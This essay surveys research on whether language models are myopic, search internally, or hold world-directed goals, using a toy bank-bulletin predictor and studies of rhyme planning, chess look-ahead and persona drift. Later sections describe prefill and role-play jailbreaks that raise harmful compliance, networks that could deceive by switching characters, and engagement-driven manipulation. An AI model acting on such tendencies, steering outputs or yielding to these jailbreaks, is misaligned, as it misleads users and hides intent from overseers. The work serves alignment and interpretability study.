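On text that the model can't change, predicting the true conditional probabilities minimises the loss on every token, and therefore the total loss. A model with enough capacity gains nothing by doing worse on one token to do better on the next. Sensitivity to later words is thus part of correct prediction. The model would be steering if it departed from the correct probabilities to favour words that make later text better for it.

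A comment under *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives an example of steering that ordinary training would not produce. A model has to predict two consecutive Fibonacci numbers, 55 and 89. It could write the first as 55.0000000000034, hiding the previous number, 34, in the decimals so it could add it to 55 later. But with teacher forcing, the hint would never reach the second prediction and would only raise the loss on the first.

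Murphy and Kinniment also suggest a test for plain predictors. Suppose "this" occurs 10,000 times in the training text, and one of those times it is followed by a strange symbol and then a long row of the letter a. A correct predictor gives the symbol a probability of 0.01%. A system trying to make its own output predictable would write it far more often, because the symbol adds 13.3 bits of loss but the row that follows adds almost none, whereas 100 tokens of ordinary English at 3 bits each would add 300. The main difficulty is finding such cases in a huge training set. The experimenter should read the probabilities directly, because software that searches for the most probable complete text could print the row of letters even if the network's probabilities were all correct.

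*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) provides indirect evidence against strong steering in base models. It compares how unpredictable a model's generated text is, according to the model's own probabilities, with the model's log loss on human text. If base models steered towards easy text, their output should become more predictable as it grew longer, but it became less predictable, while their loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly. The usual explanation is that small errors accumulate once a model generates text from its own earlier output. The largest instruction-tuned models, by contrast, produced text that was too predictable. The study did not test for myopia, and accumulating errors could hide a weak tendency to steer.

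### Which definitions next-token training meets

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three properties. A model is cognitively myopic if it does not think about the future, and value-myopic if it cares only about the accuracy of its next prediction. It is consequence-blind if it chooses outputs without regard to their effects on the future.

| Definition | Does next-token training on a fixed human archive meet it? |
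|---|---|
| Each prediction affects only its own score (per-step) | Yes |
| No prediction affects the score on another training text (per-episode) | Yes |
| The network has no reason to think ahead | No |
| Training shapes each computation only for the next token | No |
| Training takes no account of the effects of outputs | Yes |
| The trained network follows a myopic decision rule | Training does not settle this |

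The third row fails because predicting a chess player's move may require working out the opponent's reply. The fourth fails because later positions reuse computation from earlier ones, so training also shapes the earlier computation to help predict later tokens. In neither case does training reward the network for changing its output to make later text easier to predict.

The fifth row holds only for an archive that the model has not influenced. The last row is open because human-written text does not depend on the predictor's policy. Causal, functional and lonely causal reasoners would therefore give the same probabilities, 0.8 and 0.2, on the archive and have the same loss. Their answers can differ only where the text or its readers depend on the predictor, as in an archive written by a copy of the predictor.

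## Look-ahead and search inside a transformer

A network could get the right answers on the bank archive by storing them or by comparing its options each time. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for systems that compare options, specifically those that search internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective they represent explicitly.

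The definition of an optimiser concerns a system's internal structure, so behaviour alone can't settle whether a system meets it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching for a good shape. When training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and its internal objective the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective can agree with the training objective throughout training and still be different. In one of their examples, every door in the training mazes is red, so an agent rewarded for reaching doors may learn to pursue red things instead.

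For a text predictor, the definition leads to three questions:

- Does the network search, meaning that it considers several options and scores them before one of them determines the output?
- What does the objective range over: the text, the network's own prediction error, or the world outside?
- How far ahead does the search reach?

A network that compared the bank's chance of survival after each word and wrote the safer word would be an optimiser with a world-directed objective. A network that scored each word by how well it completed a rhyme would also be an optimiser, but its objective would concern only text.

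### Why next-token training shapes earlier computation

At each position in a text, a transformer computes several layers of activations. Through a mechanism called attention, later positions can read the activations at earlier ones. The loss on the tenth word therefore depends partly on what the network computed at the third, and gradient descent adjusts that earlier computation too. Let θᵢ be the copy of the weights that the network uses at position i, and ℓⱼ the loss at position j. Since all the copies are the same, the total gradient is

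Σᵢ Σ_{j ≥ i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i train each position to make its own prediction, and those with j > i train it to produce activations that are useful at later positions.

Suppose the bank archive records what happened to the bank after each bulletin. While reading the rumour, the network might work out something about the depositors that helps to predict the bank's fate but not the human's word. The loss on the later text rewards this work, but it doesn't reward changing the predicted bulletin, because of teacher forcing.

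Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why early activations may help later. In pre-caching, the network computes something for later use that is irrelevant to the current prediction. With breadcrumbs, the features most useful for the current prediction are also useful later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models by deleting the gradient terms with j > i. These models can still use earlier activations, but training never shapes those activations for later use.

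The first test used a task that favours pre-caching. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. If the switch is off, the right answer is x. If it is on, the right answer is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous positions. Computing sin(10x) at each position saves work at later positions but doesn't help at the current one. With the switch on 10% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.016 and the myopic model's was 0.97. Always answering zero would give a loss of 1.26. The ordinary model still learned to compute the sines in advance when the switch was on only 1% of the time, although about 90% of them were never needed.

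Natural language gave a much smaller difference. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on short passages.

| Model | Average log loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| Next-token training only, reading activations from the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Most of the benefit of earlier positions survives myopic training, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. The third row shows that the ordinary model loses only about 0.02 of accuracy on the current token by helping later ones. This trade-off comes from how the network allocates its limited computation, not from any attempt to make later text easier to predict. In further experiments with Pythia models, pre-caching mattered more as size increased to 2.8 billion parameters.

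Pre-caching is therefore neither search nor a preference, but it does mean that a per-token loss cannot confine a network's computation to single tokens.

### Rhymes chosen before the line

Rhyming poetry is a clear test of look-ahead, because a writer who doesn't plan the rhyme in advance may find that no word fits. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model Anthropic released in 2024, completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

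The researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million features, most of which each respond to one recognisable concept, and traced which features activated which others. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active on the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing both features in the original network and adding one for "green" affected the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break. The features also influenced the words in between, since suppressing "rabbit" changed the middle of the line to suit "habit".

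In 25 randomly chosen poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time. But Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The feature set may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning). They tested open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". The largest model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Suppressing the features for the planned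 noun made "an" less likely.

The same models showed little backward planning in couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the altered second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original ones did. The models mostly wrote the line first and retrieved the rhyme sound near its end.

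Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried the Claude intervention on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. It worked only when applied just before the rhyme. When Jacopin added a word's feature at the line break and let the model write the whole line, the word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples and left the rhyme unchanged. Jacopin had selected features that directly promote a word, which could miss a plan stored in another form, so in a final test Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the replacement. Jacopin interprets this as a limit on where the Claude result applies, not as a refutation.

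*What's the plan?* (2026) nevertheless reports both kinds of planning in 23 open models, starting at 1 billion weights. The results may differ partly because that paper looks for a family of rhymes, while Jacopin looked for a planned word. The location of the rhyme information may matter too. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) finds this information both on the last word of the first line and on the line break, but it appears on the line break only in larger models. A small model could get the rhyme from the last word, and replacing activations at the line break would not prevent that.

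Claude's "rabbit" and "habit" features look like the options in a small search, although nobody has isolated a step that scores one against the other. The objective is about text, because the chosen word has to rhyme and make sense. The plan extends to the end of the line, seven words ahead in the example, but the distance may differ on other tasks. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that information about future tokens fades quickly on one synthetic task but extends much further on a task that is easier to solve backwards.

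### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with an external search through possible moves. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the external search and asked whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network is a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each square like a token and outputs a probability for every legal move. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one does not. They count both players' moves, so the third move is the starting player's second.

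Their main method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another. They changed a detail of each position so that a different move became best, then copied the activations on one square from the changed position into the original run. Patching the square where the piece would land on the third move had an unusually large effect, lowering the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. Excluding that square and those directly involved in the change or the first move, the most influential square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

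Attention heads carry information between positions, and the researchers also found one that often passes it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Cutting this one link lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could read the third move's landing square from the activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

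Search requires comparing several lines of play, not just looking ahead along one, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network does this. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 positions with two roughly equal options. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compared the two. Cruz also found weaker traces of the fifth and seventh moves, but cannot rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

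A network may perform a search that does not control its output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the same network would choose at each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer chose the correct move but the final output did not. Look-ahead worked normally in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of the game's outcome favoured the correct move. The late layers had shifted towards safer play. When the researchers pushed the activations against this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

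The chess network shows look-ahead of up to seven moves and some evidence of search. Its objective is the closest of these cases to a world-directed one, because it ranges over positions on the board, which is the only world the network has. Its training helps explain this, since the network learned to match the choices of a search program that favoured winning positions. A text predictor trained on game records would also gain from looking ahead, but it would have to do so for both players, and its loss would be as low for correctly predicting a losing move as a winning one.

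### Gradient descent on the prompt

Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that a transformer can do this by running a form of gradient descent as it processes the prompt.

Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, followed by a new x whose y the network has to predict. A simple internal model is y = wx, with error ½ Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)². Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives w = η Σ xᵢyᵢ, so the prediction is

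η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ x).

This is a sum of the earlier answers yᵢ, each weighted by how well its xᵢ matches the new x. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention, computes exactly this sum, so each layer can carry out one step. For example, with the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and η = 0.1, three steps move w from 0 to 1, 1.5 and then 1.75, approaching the correct value of 2. The prediction for x = 3 moves from 0 to 3, 4.5 and then 5.25, approaching 6.

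*Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews the work, reports that small transformers trained on such regression problems approximate gradient descent and can learn faster variants of it. A follow-up by von Oswald and colleagues, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), extends the hypothesis to next-token prediction and calls the result mesa-optimisation. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024), Zheng, Huang and colleagues prove that training a simplified model leads to this algorithm if the data meet certain conditions. They also show that the algorithm recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition, so a network can learn the algorithm and still predict badly.

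The evidence for large language models is weaker. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a finding that replacing the answers in a prompt's examples with random ones often reduces performance only slightly. Gradient descent on random answers should reduce it much more, so the examples may mainly help the model retrieve something it learned in training.

Here the network searches over settings of a small internal model, with the objective of reducing that model's prediction error on the prompt. It uses this search only to make the next prediction. It is debatable whether the network represents the objective explicitly, since the formula uses the slope of the error without computing the error itself. Either way, the objective does not involve the bank. If the prompt listed past bulletins by a writer who chose "fail" after only 60% of bad rumours, this process would move the prediction towards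 0.6, and saving the bank would not reduce the error.

### Evidence for an objective about the world

To find a world-directed objective in the bank predictor, researchers would have to separate the network's forecasts from its preferences. They would first look for activations that encode the bank's chance of failing after each word, then for a score, computed from those forecasts, that the network uses to choose a word. They could also repeat the test that uses four accounts of depositors to distinguish a copier, a forecaster and a rescuer, editing the forecasts inside the network instead of changing the prompt.

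A more informative edit would reverse the score but leave the forecasts alone, changing the preference without changing the knowledge. The rescuer should then pick the word that ruins the bank, but still answer correctly when asked what will happen to the bank. As the overridden chess solutions show, the edits must also affect the final output, not only a middle layer. The same score would also have to operate no matter who the supposed writer was.

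A network could also favour an outcome without any recognisable search. The network that writes "hold" whenever a cue indicates real depositors needs only one stored rule. That rule would fail if "hold" began to cause panics, but a larger set of rules could cover that case. With 20 yes-or-no facts about the depositors, a table of about a million entries could list the safer word for every combination. A network using this table would rescue banks as reliably as one that worked out the consequences each time, but it would not be an optimiser under the definition.

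Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient. Stored rules become less plausible as the range of situations grows, because a table of such rules doubles in size with each additional fact. For a narrow tendency, though, finding no search is only weak evidence that the network has no preference.

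### Active-inference measures of agency

Some researchers have looked for a single quantity that would reveal a hidden optimiser. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, starts from active inference, a theory on which living things reduce surprise either by updating their beliefs or by changing the world to match them. Kapelko describes an agent as a system that minimises

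A = α L(curiosity) + β L(empowerment) + γ L(mesa).

The curiosity term is prediction error, −Σ p(x) log q(x). The empowerment term is the most information the system's actions could carry about the following state. The third term stands for the goals of any inner optimisers, and the paper gives no formula for it. To test a system, one finds a reward that would produce its behaviour, puts that reward into a standard form and measures how far it is from an ideal agent's reward. If the distance is small, the system counts as a mesa-optimiser.

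Kapelko admits that the definition rests on "rather weak formal grounds", and the bank example shows this. The curiosity term has the same formula as log loss, so a text predictor already minimises part of A just by learning to predict. Kapelko also describes curiosity as a reward for finding prediction errors and empowerment as something agents maximise, which contradicts minimising the sum unless some weights are negative.

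The empowerment term measures how much power a position offers and does not depend on what the system wants. For the bulletin and the bank it is about 0.19 bits, the most information that any way of choosing between the two words could convey. The copier, the broken printer and the rescuer all get this score because they have the same two words available, so it is not a measure of their preferences.

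The distance measure brings back the triviality problem because the result depends on which of the fitting rewards the researcher picks. The paper also does not establish that agents are likely to emerge in training. It claims that A is convex, which would make A easy to minimise, but argues only that A is smooth. How quickly training could minimise A matters only if training does minimise A, and next-token training minimises log loss instead. The paper reports no experiments on models.

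*Active Inference* (2026), a separate proposal, uses empowerment as a graded measure of agency in a toy maze. The simulated agent scores 1 bit at the start, 0 in a trap and about 1.58 bits after it reads a cue showing where the cheese is. The paper also considers "actual" empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account, and notes that an agent that loves cheese would then always score zero. This is because a system that always makes the same choice conveys no information by choosing. On the bank, the copier would score about 0.19 bits under this version because it varies its words, and a rescuer that always writes "hold" would score zero.

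## The network and the character it produces as separate candidates for agency

If a language model writes bulletins that protect a bank, the network itself may favour the bank's survival, or the prompt may describe a writer who favours it. Some researchers treat that writer as a separate candidate for agency, so one model can receive two verdicts, one on the network and one on the writer.

### The simulator view

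*Simulators* (janus, 2022) compares a text-predicting network to the laws of physics, which govern people with plans but have no plans themselves. The essay calls the network a simulator, and the characters and events in its text simulacra. In reinforcement learning, the trained policy is usually the agent, but a text predictor can write two characters with opposed aims into one scene, have either of them lose, and drop both when the scene ends.

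According to janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis", a predictive model can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. A model that predicts better doesn't necessarily produce more competent characters, because it must also predict people who make mistakes. janus also rejects the suggestion that the network is an agent that only wants to play roles well, because pretraining does not reward acting on such a wish. porby gives much the same reason for rejecting the idea that the network wants to predict well.

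Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds reach a similar view of base models in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). In one of their examples, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. The model does not pick an object at the start, but only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that fits just as well. A model could, however, commit to one object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Shanahan and colleagues similarly think of the chatbot's character as a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation proceeds. In their view, a character can appear to have goals, but the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

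*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrates the idea with a toy encyclopedia. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each of the 10,000 articles contains ten statements by a single unnamed author. Andreas trained a small network to predict this text, then used the network to generate new articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with a type A author, 33% with a type B author, and the rest only with a type O author. A simple classifier identified the author's type from the network's activations halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting activations to the average for type A articles, the network produced type A statements 89% of the time.

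Each generated article is consistent with the beliefs of some author, but the articles together do not fit any coherent set of beliefs. Andreas concludes that only the authors the network simulates have beliefs. porby says much the same about goals, and accepts that a goal-agnostic network will usually produce characters that are not goal agnostic.

### The network as a map, and the character as part of it

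Let π be the map that gives next-word probabilities for every context, and let C be the set of contexts that establish one particular character as the writer. As candidates for agency, the network is represented by the whole of π and the character by π restricted to C, with both computed by the same weights.

Fixing the prompt and counting it as part of the system can change whether the system is judged goal agnostic. A preference that depends on the prompt is conditional when the prompt is an input, but becomes unconditional when the fixed prompt is part of the system.

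Suppose one prompt for the bank predictor makes the writer a short seller, who profits if the bank fails, and another makes the writer the bank's owner. After either rumour, the short seller writes "fail" 90% of the time and the owner 10%. The last column of the table gives the MEG score for the bank's fate. This score measures how much better a supposed goal predicts the bulletins than chance does.

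| Contexts | Share of "fail" bulletins | Bank fails | Best-fitting fixed preference | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short seller only | 0.9 | 0.75 | Failure | 0.37 |
| Owner only | 0.1 | 0.35 | Survival | 0.37 |
| Both, equally often | 0.5 | 0.55 | None | 0 |

If the bank's failure has utility 1 and its survival −1, a rationality parameter of log 9, or about 2.2, makes "fail" nine times as likely as "hold", which exactly matches the short seller's bulletins. The owner's bulletins fit if the utilities are reversed. Across both prompts, half the bulletins are "fail", so no fixed preference about the bank predicts them better than a coin toss. If the utility function could refer to the prompt, a preference for whichever outcome the writer profits from would bring the score back to 0.37.

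This kind of verdict would be worthless if we could choose C too freely. If we restrict the original predictor to bad rumours, it writes "fail" 80% of the time and scores 0.19 for wanting the bank to fail. But this apparent preference disappears when the rumour changes, whereas the short seller favours failure after either rumour. MacDermott and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, count simulated characters among possible agents and suggest measuring coherence by how similar the goal is across different decisions. By that standard, C has to include varied situations, and we should choose it without looking at the outputs.

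A stricter check would add to the prompt a report that depositors now panic at "hold" instead of "fail". If the network simulated both writers well, the short seller would switch to "hold" and the owner to "fail". Each would change bulletins to pursue the same outcome as before, even though half of all bulletins would still be "fail".

Restriction does not change the conclusion about training. There is still no control incentive on the bank, because the short seller's profits do not lower the network's loss.

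### A writer inferred from its own words

If the prompt does not identify the writer, and short sellers and owners each wrote half of the archive, the network has to infer who is writing from the words so far, including words it sampled itself.

Ortega and colleagues, whose model opened a box at random and then predicted a prize inside, explain what goes wrong in such cases. Let θ be something the original writer knew but the network cannot see, such as the writer's intentions. After a word a, Bayes' rule gives

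P(θ | a) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ).

This is correct if a human wrote the word, because θ influenced the human's choice. If the network sampled the word without access to θ, the word carries no information about θ. The factor P(a | θ) should then drop out, leaving P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

| "Fail" bulletins so far | Probability of a short seller, own words as evidence | Probability that the next word is "fail" | Same probability, own words as interventions |
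|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 |

One randomly chosen first word is enough to make the network write mostly as a short seller. If that word had been "hold", the network would have written mostly as an owner.

Ortega and colleagues show the effect of this error in a game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A model imitates an expert who knows the best arm and chooses it 60% of the time. In three runs of twenty rounds, a model that counted its own choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of the runs it settled mainly on a wrong arm. In three other runs, a model that treated its choices as interventions tried more arms and mostly chose the best one by the end.

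However, the model is less clearly wrong to treat its own words as evidence of the writer's identity. Its choices cannot change which slot machine arm is best, but if the prompt leaves the writer's identity open, there may be no fact about who the writer is until the text settles it. When the network samples each word using all the earlier ones as evidence, its complete texts have the same mix as the archive, with half by consistent short sellers and half by consistent owners. If it treated its own words as interventions, it would in effect choose between the two positions at random every morning, which neither kind of writer does. Treating its own words as evidence therefore lets a character persist through a conversation, even though the same inference misleads the model about slot machines.

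The error returns when the writer's identity is evidence about the world, for example if short sellers in the archive mostly wrote about banks that really were weak.

To correct this, Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching. The model samples its own action, an expert reveals what they would have done, and the model's loss depends on the probability it gave the expert's action. The interaction then continues from the model's action. A fixed archive can't provide this training because each recorded conversation continues from what the human wrote. In a chat, the model would also need to treat the user's words as observations and its own as interventions.

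The difference is small when other evidence already identifies the writer. If the prompt makes an owner 99% likely, one "fail" raises the probability of a short seller from 1% to 8%, two in a row raise it to 45%, and three raise it to 88%. A clear prompt therefore makes a character harder to replace, but enough out-of-character text can still replace it.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that users often get a chatbot to answer a harmful request by starting its reply themselves, with words such as "Sure, I'm happy to help you". Helping is then the continuation most consistent with that opening.

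### When one character appears almost everywhere

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe post-training as refining the Assistant, one of the many characters the network learned to simulate in pretraining. If the network produces this character in nearly every context, the distinction between the character and the network may stop mattering. Shanahan and colleagues raise a related doubt even about base models. They write that once a system's role-play affects the world, for example through email, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

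In the bank example, the network's score does approach the owner's score as the owner appears more often.

| Share of contexts with the owner as writer | Share of "fail" bulletins | MEG for the bank's fate, all contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 18% | 0.22 |
| 99% | 10.8% | 0.35 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.37 |

The objection succeeds for forecasting tomorrow's bulletin, because at 99% treating the network as an owner loses almost nothing. But anyone who can choose the prompt can still make the network produce the short seller, whose score of 0.37 for wanting failure has not changed. The reply to the objection is therefore that the network can still produce other characters. How much this matters for real models depends on how many contexts still produce those characters after fine-tuning.

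Some evidence suggests that the Assistant's preferences affect text well beyond its own replies. In the coin test, which Nguyen later ran on open models, the model continues a user's message in which a coin flip decides the task, so the Assistant is not the speaker. In one version, heads led to a simple probability calculation and tails to a plan to poison a city's water. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favoured the preferred task across 50 variants, while its base model usually gave each result about 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it was asked to continue a plain document, with no chat format, that began as instructions for making anthrax.

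Other evidence supports the reply. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, the model continued the text as if it came from a programming notebook file, much as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. They report that this is typical outside chats and take it as evidence against the network having strong goals of its own.

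*The Assistant Axis* measures how easily other characters appear within chats. It compares the default activations of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) with their activations while they played 275 roles. The difference gives an internal direction that shows how close a model is to its default character. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of a set of harmful questions without any special prompt, and to between 65% and 89% when told to play a character likely to comply.

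The models could also leave their default character without a deliberate attack. A frontier model played the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the default character when helping with code or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. The researchers conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant.

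The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a reply's position along this direction, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The researchers infer that the position depends mainly on what the user has just written, not on the model's previous position. This suggests that the model's own words do less to maintain or change this character than one might expect from Ortega and colleagues' analysis. The evidence is imperfect, though, because each user message also responds to the earlier conversation.

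A model can leave its default character without becoming harmful. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful answers in the next turn (between 0.39 and 0.52).

The researchers could also stabilize the character by raising the activations along the direction to a set minimum whenever they fell below it. In Qwen and Llama, this removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers to character-based prompts without reducing overall scores on four ability tests. Post-training had therefore left the character much less stable than it could have been. All three models are older than today's leading systems, which may be more stable.

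These results indicate that fine-tuning can give a network preferences that show up even when the Assistant isn't speaking, so not every fine-tuned model is a neutral simulator. But a conclusion about the Assistant doesn't automatically apply to the other characters the same network can still produce.

### A preference in the choice of character

A network could also favour an outcome that none of its characters favours. Marks and colleagues call this the router view. For example, if a company trained a chatbot to keep users engaged, the network could learn to switch between characters according to how each user responds, even if no character wanted to hold the user's attention.

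Deception can arise in the same way. In their example, a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or it could answer as Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, Bob's denial is sincere, so examining each character for dishonesty would not reveal any.

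We can write this choice as a separate part of the map:

π(word | context) = Σ r(k | context) πₖ(word | context),

where πₖ describes how character k writes and r(k | context) is the probability that the network writes as k. In an accurate predictor, r is simply the share of such contexts that writers like k produced in the archive.

Suppose honest optimists and honest pessimists each wrote half of the bulletins. Optimists write "hold" 90% of the time because they believe the bank is sound, and pessimists write "fail" 90% of the time because they believe it isn't. A faithful predictor uses each character half the time, and the bank fails 55% of the time. Another network uses the optimist 80% of the time whenever real depositors are reading. It writes "fail" in 26% of those bulletins, and the bank's failure rate falls to 43%. The tendency to save the bank lies in r, not in either character,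 so a test restricted to one character would miss it.

The coin results fit several of these accounts. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, that it may predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or that the Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes. They don't think the evidence distinguishes between these explanations. They expect training to reuse existing characters because that is a simple way to produce the behaviour developers reward. But reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed networks without human examples, as it has in chess and Go, so a much larger amount of post-training could create agency that belongs to no character. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, but Marks and colleagues had not noticed their account becoming less accurate.

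An archive with known proportions of optimists and pessimists would allow a direct test. Experimenters could leave the writer unspecified, tell the network that depositors either will or will not read the bulletin, and count how often each character appears. If optimists appear more often when the network is told that depositors will read it, the experimenters should repeat the test with depositors who panic when they read "hold". A network that was choosing characters to save the bank would then switch to pessimists, but one that had learned to sound cheerful in public would not.
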